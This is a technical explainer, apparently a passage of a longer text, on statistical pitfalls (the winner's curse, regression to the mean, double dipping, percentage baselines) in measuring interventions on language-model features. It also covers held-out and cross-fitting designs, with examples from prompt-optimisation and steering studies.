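A researcher who does everything else correctly can still overstate an effect by choosing which features to highlight based on their measured responses. Suppose the 100 most active features each have a true effect of −0.20. If the researcher measures them with fresh controls but then highlights the ten that responded most, those ten would show an average effect of about −1.2.

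Reporting only statistically significant effects also exaggerates them on average. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that the exaggeration is worse when a study has less power, meaning a smaller chance of detecting the effect. By their formula, a single feature with a true effect of −0.20 and a standard error of 0.57 reaches significance about 6% of the time. When it does, the estimated size of the effect averages nearly seven times the true size, and the sign is wrong about one time in six.

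The researcher might instead choose between interventions. Suppose 20 useless steering directions are each tried on the same 100 features and compared with one shared control measurement. Luck in the control shifts all 20 results equally, so only luck in the treated measurements affects which direction looks best. That luck would make the best of the 20 seem to lower activity by about 0.07.

### Instructions that a model rewrites for itself

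Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied this problem in systems that edit their own instructions. In each round, a language model receives its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The system scores every version on the same small set of test items as the current instruction, so each comparison is paired, and keeps the best version if it beats the current score. The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K). They kept another 600 items per task out of selection to measure true accuracy.

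Their model of the noise is

measured gain = true gain + c + η

The error c comes from the current instruction's score and is the same for all candidates in a round, like luck in the shared control above. The error η differs between candidates. If s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains and e is that of η, then σ² = s² + e² is the variance of the measured gains within a round. The share of it that is real, h² = s²/σ², is the reliability of the differences between candidates. The best-scoring candidate's gain is then too high by an expected

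(1 − h²) × σ × κ + E[c]

where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.03 for four candidates. The first term has the same form as the expected fall of a selected group of features. E[c] is zero if the items are fresh.

For example, suppose the true gains have a standard deviation of 7 points, as in most of the TREC runs, and η, measured with 16 items, has the same standard deviation. The expected overstatement is then about 5 points. With 256 items, the standard deviation of η falls to 1.75 points and the expected overstatement to 0.4.

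Keeping only improvements makes this worse when most candidates are harmful. Suppose a single candidate truly lowers accuracy by e points. It is kept only if luck raises its measured accuracy by more than e, and in those cases luck adds 1.53e on average. The system therefore records an average gain of 0.53e for a change that lowers accuracy by e. Harmful candidates were common in practice. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the current one, depending on the model and task.

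Hu and Tang tested the noise model on 72 changes that systems accepted in their first round, before any items were reused. They estimated the spread of true gains from separate earlier runs. With 16 items, the average overstatement was 9.1 points, and the model gave 9.0. The model was much less accurate for individual tasks. On Banking77, for example, the average overstatement was 12.9 points and the model gave 7.0, though that average came from only four changes.

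With 16 items, later changes were overstated by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 the model implies. Reusing the items may explain the difference. Once a lucky instruction is adopted, its inflated score becomes the control for every later candidate, which makes their gains look smaller. This could protect the system from some bad changes but also make it reject good ones. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in and do not claim to have isolated it.

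### Which predictions held up

For the main study, Hu and Tang fixed five hypotheses in a dated plan before the first run. They used four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each design. In the clearest result, the final score on the selection items exceeded accuracy on the 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the system selected on 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it selected on 256. The reduction in this gap was statistically significant in three of the four combinations and fell just short of significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

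They also expected larger selection sets to produce better instructions. On TREC the true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one, but GSM8K showed no detectable improvement. An earlier exploratory study had suggested that selection on 16 items could make a system worse on Banking77. That loss did not recur. True accuracy changed by −0.6 points (standard error 0.7), while the score on the selection items rose by 12.5.

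Contrary to hypothesis, two stricter acceptance rules did not beat the simple rule of keeping the best scorer. One rule shrank each measured gain using the results of earlier runs and accepted a candidate only if the shrunk gain was positive. Over whole runs with 16 items, it ended 2.1 points below the simple rule. The other rule chose a candidate on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half, and it ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was significant. The shrinkage rule had done better than the simple rule in isolated decisions on fresh items, mainly by accepting fewer changes, but this advantage did not carry over to long runs on reused items.

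The difference between reported and true gains was starker for Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, when it started from an instruction that was already good. With 16 selection items, the average reported gain on TREC was 14.8 points, while true accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On Banking77, the reported gain was 11.7 points and the true gain was 0.2. These averages combine four planned runs with four that Hu and Tang added after seeing the first results.

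### Two prompt optimisers

The same gap appeared in two existing tools for improving prompts. GEPA rewrites an instruction based on its failures and returns the version that scores best on a validation set. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed set of instructions and searches among them. Hu and Tang ran each tool five times per condition, starting from a one-sentence instruction. The table gives the average gains in percentage points, measured after 2,250 evaluations for GEPA.

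| Tool and task | Validation items | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The reported gains are in the validation scores that the tools use to choose a version, not in the tools' published results. The GEPA paper, for example, reports accuracy on separate test sets.

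GEPA's true gains were no larger with 256 validation items than with 16. Scoring a candidate on the smaller set takes fewer evaluations, so GEPA could try about ten times as many candidates on the same budget. An instruction chosen with 16 items can therefore be as good as one chosen with 256, even if its measured gain is badly overstated. MIPROv2, however, chose from nearly the same candidates in both conditions, and on TREC its true gain doubled with the larger set.

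The formula predicted that GEPA's overstatement would grow with more candidates and fewer items. Where the overstatement was large, though, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted size. One likely reason is that GEPA builds its candidates from versions it had already selected on the same items.

### Checking the result on 64 unused items

As a remedy, Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on items that played no part in selection. This is still a paired contrast, but its errors are now independent of the selection. They did this after 19 rounds with 64 items, which took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the system had already used to score candidates with 16 items.

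Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the gains the systems reported were too high by an average of 10.8 points, while the true gain averaged 6.2 points. Checking the gains on unused items removed this bias and reduced the root-mean-square error of a single estimate from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as the average gain. Part of it comes from error in the 300-item score that Hu and Tang used as the true value. Based on how error shrinks with more items, the 64-item check alone would be off by about 5.2 points, and reducing that to 2 would take roughly 430 items. The study covers only short instructions and automatically scored tasks, so the figures may differ for agents or programming.

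### Shrinking a selected effect

When there is no budget for new measurements, the researcher can shrink the selected estimates instead. Van Zwet and Cator assume that true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ. If b is the estimated effect and se its standard error, the best estimate of the true effect is

b* = b × τ² / (τ² + se²)

This is the earlier formula for shrinking baselines, applied to effects whose average is zero.

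Suppose the intervention lowers features by 0.20 on average, and its true effects vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.2. The 100 features with the largest apparent reductions would show an average change of −1.80. True differences between features account for only 11% of the variance in the contrasts (0.04 out of 0.36), so shrinkage keeps 11% of the distance from the overall average and gives an expected true effect of −0.38 for these 100 features.

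No further correction for selection is needed in this case, because the formula already gives the expected true effect of features with a particular estimate, and that expectation doesn't depend on whether the researcher reports them. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that this reasoning works for a company that tests many different product changes and estimates the effects of those it launches, but not for one that tests a single change many times and keeps only the successful tests. Similarly, a researcher can shrink the estimate for the best of 10,000 features, but would need a separate correction after measuring one feature on 20 sets of texts and reporting the result from the best set.

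Shrinkage depends on the assumed distribution of true effects (the prior). In the example, the estimate would be −0.25 if the researcher assumed a τ of 0.1 and −0.73 if they assumed 0.4. With 10,000 features, the researcher can estimate τ² well by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the contrasts. The sampling error would be about 0.005, compared with a true value of 0.04. With only 100 features, it would be about 0.05, which is larger than τ² itself.

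As with baselines, the shape of the distribution matters. Suppose 99% of features don't respond at all and the other 1% truly fall by 2. The standard deviation of the effects is again about 0.2, but about three quarters of the features with the largest apparent reductions do respond, and the group's average true effect is about −1.5. The formula would shrink the estimate to −0.25, about a sixth of the true average.

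Mudd and colleagues handle such cases by setting the amount of shrinkage separately for each experiment, so that very large estimates shrink less. They tested this on 167 online experiments, each repeated in a second study. Compared with the unadjusted estimates, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12% and their method reduced it by 21%. But the unadjusted 90% intervals already had 92% coverage, so selection had probably not distorted these results much.

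Hu and Tang also applied shrinkage to their systems' reported gains. With 16 items, it cut the average overstatement from 10.8 points to 0.7 without any extra evaluations. But for individual combinations of model, task and selection-set size, the remaining bias ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points under the simple acceptance rule. Shrinkage used the differences between candidates, which don't reflect luck that all the candidates share.

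### A correction without a prior

Public leaderboards also select on paired results, because all the models answer the same tasks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much luck inflates the top score by resampling the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, they repeatedly draw about 270 tasks with replacement and rank the 173 models again. Each time, they measure how far the new winner's score on the resample exceeds its score on the full set. They average these differences and scale the result down, because the resamples are smaller than the full set, to estimate the inflation.

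The two tied leaders had scored 79.2%, and the method lowers their score to 78.3%. The difference is small but matters for claims of progress, because seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of the tasks and scored them on the other half. The average error in the winner's score fell from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

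A researcher could resample texts and rank features by their contrasts in the same way. The method makes no assumption about the distribution of effects, but its proofs assume that the number of models stays fixed while the number of tasks grows, so they offer little assurance for 10,000 features measured on a few hundred texts.

### Effects that depend on the level

Even if the researcher never selects on the contrast, the intervention's effect may depend on how active a feature is on the texts used. If the intervention changes activity by a fixed amount, the expected contrast is the same on the selection texts and on fresh texts. But suppose it cuts activity by 10%, and all the noise comes from the choice of texts. The top 100 features average 2.33 on the selection texts without the intervention, so the contrast is −0.23. On fresh texts they average 1.48, so the contrast is −0.15.

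Pairing removed the false drop of 0.85, but the selection texts are still atypical, so only the −0.15 describes the intervention's effect on other texts.

A common intervention is to remove a feature entirely, by subtracting its direction multiplied by its current activation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) contrasts this with steering, which adds the same vector every time. Removal therefore changes the model's activations most on the texts where the feature is most active, which are the texts that helped get it selected.

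A bigger edit to the activations doesn't always have a bigger effect on the output. When Gemma 2 9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey, removing one feature changed the activations four times as much as removing another, but hardly affected the probability of "Turkish". Removing the other feature raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after their main analysis, so it shows that a bigger edit can have a smaller effect, but not how often this happens.

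A plot of each feature's change against its starting level is a poor test for a proportional effect. Clifton and Clifton show in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (2019) that a change is always correlated with the baseline from which it is calculated. Plotting T − C against C doesn't help, because if the errors are independent, a uniform effect produces the same slope of −0.64 as it does when T − B is plotted against B.

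The researcher can check whether the effect varies with the baseline by plotting T − C against the selection baseline, B. If T and C come from fresh texts, their errors are unrelated to the error in B, so a uniform effect gives a slope of zero. A 10% cut gives a slope of −0.036, and dividing this by the reliability of B, 0.36, recovers the true value of −0.10.

### Floors and ceilings

A prompt that rarely fails has little room to improve. In the earlier example, the prompts' true failure rates average 20%, and half are below 16%. Suppose a fix lowers each prompt's rate by 30 percentage points, or to zero if it starts below 30%. The prompts that failed at least eight times out of ten have a true average of 63%, and the fix lowers that average by almost exactly 30 points. Across all the prompts, it lowers the average by 17 points, because about three quarters of them start below 30%.

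The paired contrast is accurate in both groups. The selected prompts improved more because they had more room to improve, so this doesn't mean that the fix suits difficult prompts especially well.

Stroke researchers have debated a similar pattern. According to the proportional recovery rule, most patients regain a fixed share of the movement they lost, and studies have found strong correlations between initial impairment and improvement. *Recovery after stroke* argues that many of these correlations are misleading because patients' scores cluster at the top of a finite scale. Such misleading correlations can arise without measurement noise. For example, if a fix eliminated failures on every prompt, each prompt's improvement would equal its old failure rate, so the two would correlate perfectly however the fix worked.

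*Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* replies with methods designed to avoid these artefacts, and still finds real associations in several datasets. So a ceiling makes the simple correlation poor evidence for a proportional effect, but doesn't rule one out. A researcher can at least report how many prompts reached zero in the treated runs.

### Percentages of the wrong baseline

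A researcher can measure the effect correctly and still misstate it as a percentage. In the running example with an additive effect, the selected features average 2.33 at selection, 1.48 in the control measurement and 1.28 with the intervention. There are three ways to calculate the reduction:

| Calculation | Reduction |
|---|---|
| (2.33 − 1.28) / 2.33 | 45% |
| (1.48 − 1.28) / 2.33 | 8.6% |
| (1.48 − 1.28) / 1.48 | 13.5% |

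The last figure is the true reduction in activity on fresh texts. The first includes regression to the mean. The second divides the right difference by a baseline inflated by chance, so it understates the intervention's effect.

Averaging readings across features before dividing is also safer than averaging the features' separate percentages. Suppose a feature has a true level of 1.0, the intervention does nothing and the treated measurement is exactly 1.0. If the control reads 0.5 or 1.5 equally often, the calculated change is +100% half the time and −33% the other half, which averages to a false increase of 33%. Control readings close to zero produce much larger errors.

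This happened in the medical trial described in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*. People who had given up statins because of side effects spent some periods on statins, some on a placebo and some on no tablets. The investigators planned to calculate the proportion of each person's symptoms on statins that also appeared on the placebo, then average these ratios. But some people had fewer symptoms on statins than on no tablets, and the average came to 2.2, with a confidence interval from −62.3 to 66.7. Pooling the scores before dividing gave 0.90.

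Dividing by the baseline also makes it hard to tell whether more active features lose a larger percentage. Tu (2016), in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, shows that percentage reduction and baseline are normally correlated even when the true percentage is the same for everyone. If r is the correlation between the two measurements, the expected correlation is about √((1 − r)/2) rather than zero. In 47 cases of gum disease, the correlation between baseline pocket depth and percentage reduction after surgery was 0.354. This was below the expected 0.63, so the result pointed to a smaller percentage reduction in deeper pockets, although the positive correlation seemed to show a larger one.

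Tu suggests comparing the standard deviation divided by the mean before and after treatment, since a uniform percentage cut leaves this ratio unchanged. But the test fails when noise doesn't shrink with the activity. If true levels fall by 10% and the noise stays the same, the ratio for the 10,000 features rises from 0.50 to 0.54, and we would wrongly conclude that the most active features lost a smaller percentage.

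### Selected features and all the others

An unbiased estimate of the effect on the 100 most active features may not hold for the other 9,900. A 10% cut lowers the selected features by 0.15 on fresh texts, but the average feature by only 0.10. The simplest way to estimate the effect on the whole population is to measure the paired contrast on randomly drawn features.

The average may not describe every selected unit either. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* gives an example from a task in which a model reads a sentence about two people and must name the one who receives something. One feature was involved only when the two names came in a particular order, but removing it changed the average result over the whole dataset, which made it seem to matter for the task in general. The post recommends reporting the variance of an effect as well as its average.

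Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how much the effect of steering varies from prompt to prompt. They built steering directions for 36 kinds of behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and tested them on other prompts, comparing each prompt with and without steering. The average effect was in the intended direction, but on about a third of the prompts steering made the model less likely to give the intended answer. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

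These reversals are unlikely to be noise, because Braun and colleagues compared the model's scores for each answer instead of sampling its replies. With noisy measurements, the same count could be misleading. If an intervention lowered every feature by 0.20 and each contrast had a noise standard deviation of 0.57, about 36% of the features would still appear to rise.

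## Selecting on one set of prompts and measuring on another

A paired contrast on the selection prompts still overstates how active the selected features are, and it exaggerates any effect that the researcher picked for its size. Both errors come from using the same prompts for selection and measurement. Researchers can avoid them by keeping some prompts out of the selection and measuring the chosen features only on those.

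### The procedure

1. Group the prompts by source or template, and divide the groups into a selection set and a held-out set.
2. Measure every feature on the selection set and choose the ones to study. Settle the layer, direction and strength of the intervention here too.
3. Write down the list and stop changing it.
4. Measure the listed features on the held-out set without the intervention (C) and with it (T). Use the same prompts for both and, if the model writes responses, the same new seeds.
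5. Report the average of C, the average of T and their average difference with its standard error.

The selection baseline now decides only which features are on the list. If the two sets of prompts are independent, the noise in C has nothing to do with the reason a feature was listed, so it averages zero:

E[C | selected] = E[θ | selected]

The average of C is therefore an unbiased estimate of the listed features' true level. C is also the fresh control, so the researcher doesn't need a third measurement. In the running example, C averages 1.48 and T averages 1.28, which gives the correct cut of 13.5%.

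When the units are prompts, a researcher can't measure a selected prompt on other prompts, so the researcher holds out responses instead, as in the earlier example of prompts that failed at least eight times out of ten.

If the researcher wrote the fix after studying the failing prompts, it may work only on those prompts, so testing it on fresh responses to them is not enough. For a fairer test, the researcher can take prompts they have never read, select the failing ones by the same rule, and then measure the fix on fresh responses to those.

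### Four designs compared

The table applies four designs to the 100 features, assuming all the noise comes from the choice of texts. The first compares T on new texts with the old baseline. The second measures C and T on the selection texts. The third measures both on held-out texts but uses different texts or seeds for each. The fourth also uses held-out texts, with the same texts and seeds for both.

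| Design | Level without intervention (true: 1.48) | Additive effect (true: −0.20) | Effect of a 10% cut (true: −0.15) | Effect picked for its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused baseline | 2.33 | −1.05 | −1.00 | Overstated |
| Paired on selection prompts | 2.33 | −0.20 | −0.23 | Overstated |
| Held-out baseline | 1.48 | −0.20 | −0.15 | Correct |
| Held-out and paired, shared seeds | 1.48 | −0.20 | −0.15 | Correct |

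The last column is correct only if the researcher picked the effect on the selection set. The two held-out designs have the same expected results, but the one with shared texts and seeds is usually more precise.

### Double dipping in neuroscience

Neuroscientists call the mistake in the first two designs circular analysis, or "double dipping". Makin and Orban de Xivry define it as selecting parts of the data after the fact, by a criterion related to the outcome, and then running the statistical test on the same data. Their example of grouping neurons by baseline activity is a case of the reused baseline.

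Researchers can also double dip when they choose which time windows to analyze. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* cites an early study in which the researchers chose time windows "after inspection of difference waves". They looked for the moments when two conditions differed and then tested the difference at those moments. Pairing can't correct this because the researchers selected on the contrast itself.

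The catalogue praises the study for being open about this. It suggests that researchers more often alternate between plotting and testing for months, until they lose track of which came first. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* warns that circularity is often hard to notice. Dividing the data before looking at any results is therefore safer than searching for circularity afterwards.

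### Duplicates and shared templates

A split works only if chance errors in the two sets of prompts are independent, and near-duplicates across the sets break that independence. Near-duplicates are common in generated data. Mei and Ma had GPT-5.4 write prompts until they had 1,000 acceptable ones, and they rejected 106 candidates as duplicates.

If a share d of the held-out texts are copies of selection texts, that share of the chance inflation in the selected features' baselines remains, and C averages 1.48 + 0.85d. If a fifth of the texts are copies, the average is 1.65. An additive effect would still be measured as −0.20, but it would appear as a 12% cut instead of 13.5%. An effect selected for its size would still be overestimated, by a fifth as much as on the selection texts.

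Assigning prompts to the two sets one at a time makes this likely, because two versions of a prompt can end up in different sets. In their work on safety classifiers, Mei and Ma grouped exact and near duplicates before dividing the data, and kept all variants of a prompt in the same set.

Shared templates can have a similar effect. Mei and Ma altered prompts in six ways, such as adding irrelevant context, and used five templates for each, with three versions per template. Their 95% agreement in direction came from new versions of the templates used for selection. When they left a whole template out of the selection, agreement on that template was 89% if they required all four remaining templates to agree, and 85% if they required only three. Part of the drop may come from selecting on four templates instead of five. But the lower figures are the relevant ones for a claim about how features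 respond to irrelevant context in general.

Dividing by source also changes what C estimates. If the selection set contains news articles and the held-out set contains code, the features' true levels may differ between the two, and some of the fall from B to C will reflect that difference rather than regression to the mean. The contrast is still correct for code, but a claim about text in general needs several sources in each set.

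### Reusing the held-out set

The held-out set gives unbiased estimates only while the researcher makes no choices based on it. Tuning the intervention on it brings back the winner's curse. If a researcher tries eight layers and five strengths on that set, the best of the 40 settings will seem to lower the activity of the 100 features by about 0.09, even if none of the settings has any effect. This figure assumes that the noise is independent across settings. Neighbouring strengths would give similar results, which would reduce the bias but not remove it. Hu and Tang's self-improving systems overstated their gains for the same reason.

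A third set of prompts solves this. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied whether a language model's explanation of an answer uses the computation that produced the answer. A hash, which turns each question's identity into a fixed but arbitrary number, assigned every question to one of three sets. Eftekharizadeh built the measurements on a development set, fixed the remaining choices on a selection set and analysed the test set once. (A hash always puts the same question in the same set, but it doesn't keep near-duplicates together.)

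Eftekharizadeh also required researchers to choose the layer before seeing the effect of an intervention there. They could not keep raising the intervention's strength until the model's text changed, or replace a method that had failed on the test set. If a researcher tries one method after another until one succeeds, the success may be luck.

The choice of control still matters when the split is clean. The questions in this study included a sentence that attributed a wrong answer to an expert. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted which answer the sentence named (R² = 0.95). Intervening on that direction had a larger effect than intervening on a matched random direction. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of it did not depend on which answer the sentence named.

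### How much data to hold out

Holding out prompts leaves fewer for selection. Suppose the researcher in the running example has no other texts. Using all of them for selection gives a noise variance of 0.16. If the researcher holds out half, the noise variance doubles to 0.32 and reliability falls from 0.36 to 0.22. The selected features are then less active, with a true average of 1.37 instead of 1.48.

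If T and C have a correlation of 0.8 and the features are independent, the standard error of the average effect is 0.036. Using 80% of the texts for selection raises the true average to 1.45 and the standard error to 0.057. Using only 20% for selection lowers the true average to 1.25 and the standard error to 0.028. A researcher should therefore use more texts for selection if the main goal is to find the most active features, and hold out more if it is to measure an effect.

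Mei and Ma tested this trade-off by dividing 15 variants of each prompt in four ways. They calculated the split-half reliability of the response in the selected features and, for comparison, in the average of all features, which involves no selection. They also measured the overlap between the features selected in different random splits, as a share of the features in either selection.

| Variants for selection | Variants for measurement | Reliability, selected features | Reliability, all features | Overlap of selections |
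|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 0.773 | 0.861 | 0.393 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.802 | 0.798 | 0.539 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.714 | 0.695 | 0.527 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.681 | 0.617 | 0.654 |

As more variants are used for selection, reliability for all features falls steadily, presumably because fewer variants remain to measure them. Reliability for the selected features rises at first, then falls. Adding two variants to the selection set seems to improve the choice of features enough to outweigh the loss of measurements, but adding more does not. The best of the four splits used a third of the variants for selection, though a different split might be best with noisier features or a different number of variants.

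### Swapping the halves

Cross-fitting makes better use of limited data. The researcher selects features on the first half of the texts and measures them on the second, then selects on the second half and measures on the first. Averaging the two results uses every text for measurement, and no feature is measured on the texts used to select it. In the running example, this would lower the standard error from 0.036 to about 0.025 if the two results are independent, though they may not be entirely, because both use both halves of the texts.

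The two lists of features will differ, often greatly. With a reliability of 0.22 in each half, only about four of the 100 features would appear on both lists. A cross-fitted result therefore describes features selected by a given method, not one particular list. If the researcher then selects 100 features using all the texts, their true average will be 1.48, but the cross-fitted estimate of that average will be about 1.37 because each of its lists came from only half the texts.

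Using more parts narrows this gap. With five parts, the researcher selects on four and measures on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served once for measurement. Every list then comes from 80% of the texts, and the expected level is 1.45.

### Features chosen by attribution and by correlation

Guo and colleagues used five parts to compare ways of selecting features. Correlation picks features whose activity rises and falls with the probability of the right answer across prompts. Attribution uses the model's gradients to estimate how much removing each feature would change that probability. Because attribution picks features with large estimated effects on the selection prompts, testing it on the same prompts would give it an unfair advantage.

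The study covered four models and 11 tasks. For each task, Guo and colleagues took up to 200 prompts, used each method to choose up to ten features on four fifths of them, and removed those features on the remaining fifth. Removing the features chosen by attribution had the larger effect in all 28 combinations of model and task that they tested. The average difference was 0.95 standard deviations of the answer's log probability (95% interval 0.29 to 2.15). The difference was about 2.0 for Gemma 2 9B and between 0.2 and 0.4 for the other three models.

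Attribution did less well against FDFI, a method that ranks features by importance while accounting for dependence between them. Attribution had the larger effect in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the interval for the average difference ran from −0.18 to 1.44, and FDFI did better on Gemma 2 2B. Guo and colleagues planned these comparisons before running them, but after seeing their main results. They also note that a larger effect on the answer does not necessarily make an intervention better.

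In another test, Guo and colleagues computed attribution and measured the effect of steering on the same prompts. For small pushes, attribution ranked the feature with the largest effect first in all 28 combinations, compared with about three expected by chance. They treat this result as descriptive and rely on the held-out test for the fairer comparison.

Mei and Ma compared their method, which selects features with large and consistent changes in activity, with selecting the features that have the largest weights in a safety classifier. A feature with a large weight contributes little to a change in the classifier's score if its activity hardly changes. On held-out variants, the features from their method contributed about twice as much to the change in score as those selected by weight (0.240 against 0.110 in Gemma 3 4B, and 0.370 against 0.188 in Llama 3.1 8B).

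### Predicting which features will steer well

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) selected features using a single prompt, "In my experience,". They amplified each feature and scored how strongly this promoted the words associated with it. They then steered with the features on 50 other prompt openings. Text generated with features that scored at least 0.9 contained 1.1 to 1.4 associated words on average, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for all features. Randomly chosen groups of features of the same size showed no significant improvement.

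The feature selection doesn't bias the results, but the tuning of the steering strength may. Arad and colleagues chose the steering strength that gave the best ratio of associated words to perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is. If they calculated that ratio on the 50 texts used for the results, the averages are somewhat too high. The comparison with random groups should be less affected, because the same tuning applied to all features.

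Arad and colleagues' headline improvement of two to three times also depends on the baseline. On a steering benchmark, their selected features scored 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at another, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in an earlier study of autoencoder features. But their own method without selection already scored 0.293 and 0.387. Selection therefore improved the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2, and the rest of the gain must come from other differences between the studies.

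*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) held out both features and texts. Duan measured the stability and collateral of steering with 300 features in each of four models. Stability is how consistently a feature pushes the output in the same direction across texts, and collateral is how many other features it disturbs for an effect of a given size. Duan trained a statistical model to predict both from measurements that need no steering, used it to rank features outside the training set, and steered with the highest- and lowest-ranked features on new texts.

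| Model | Stability, predicted best | Stability, predicted worst | Collateral, predicted best | Collateral, predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The differences in stability and collateral were both significant in GPT-2. Only the stability difference was significant in Pythia, and only the collateral difference in Gemma and Llama. The collateral difference in GPT-2 was no longer significant after the stricter of two corrections for multiple tests. Each group had only 25 to 32 features, so the study could have missed modest differences.

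### Errors that a split cannot remove

Selecting on one set of prompts and measuring on another removes the bias caused by luck, because luck differs between the two sets, but it doesn't remove an error that both sets share. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that a shared error can produce large false gains when researchers predict outcomes instead of measuring them.

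They consider a researcher who uses past data to decide which treatment each person should get. Nobody has tried the new assignments, so the researcher fits a statistical model that predicts their outcomes. Let R be the predicted outcome minus the true expected outcome for a given person and treatment. Then

expected predicted benefit = true benefit + average of R over the chosen treatments

Fitting one model to choose treatments and another to evaluate them makes the two models' random errors independent. But if both models overrate the same treatments, the researcher will tend to choose those treatments, and the average of R will be positive.

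In one of their examples, the benefit of a treatment rises in a straight line up to a certain dose and then falls to zero at the maximum dose. If the peak is at 99% of the maximum dose, a straight line fitted to doses spread evenly over the range has a typical error of only 6% of the peak benefit. But the fitted line keeps rising, so choosing the dose with the highest predicted benefit means choosing the maximum, where the predicted benefit is 99.5% of the peak and the true benefit is zero. The example assumes unlimited data without noise, so a second sample would give the same line.

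Steering can have a similar turning point. Arad and colleagues describe a feature that made the model write coherently about hair at a moderate strength but only repeat the word "hair" at a high one. A line fitted mostly to moderate strengths would not predict this repetition.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They designed the data so that no assignment could do better than a random one, yet evaluating assignments by predicted outcomes gave an estimated employment gain of about 60%. Published studies of such programmes had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The real programmes may still have raised employment. After seeing the criticism, the researchers behind one of them re-estimated its gains without relying on predicted outcomes.

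The problem may be widespread. Bastani and colleagues reviewed 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science*, and 53 of them used predictions to evaluate their decisions.

Direct measurement avoids this error because a researcher can run a language model on the same prompts with and without the intervention. Both T and C are then observed, so the contrast involves no prediction. Bastani and colleagues note that simple averages also remain unbiased when everyone receives the same treatment and the number of treatments to compare is finite. The researcher must still make the final comparison on data not used in the selection.

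The error can return if a researcher reports effects predicted by attribution instead of measured ones. When Guo and colleagues steered features at five times their maximum activation, the actual effect differed from the predicted one by more than half for most features. Selecting features by attribution would favour those whose effects the gradients overestimate, and reporting their attribution on held-out prompts would not correct this. Guo and colleagues avoided the problem in their held-out comparison by removing the features and measuring the effect.

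Grading by a language model can cause a similar error. If the grader favours long answers, a researcher who picks the steering direction with the best grades will tend to pick one that lengthens answers, and the same bias will make the grades on the held-out prompts too high. To detect this, the researcher needs another measure of quality, such as human grades for a sample of the held-out responses.
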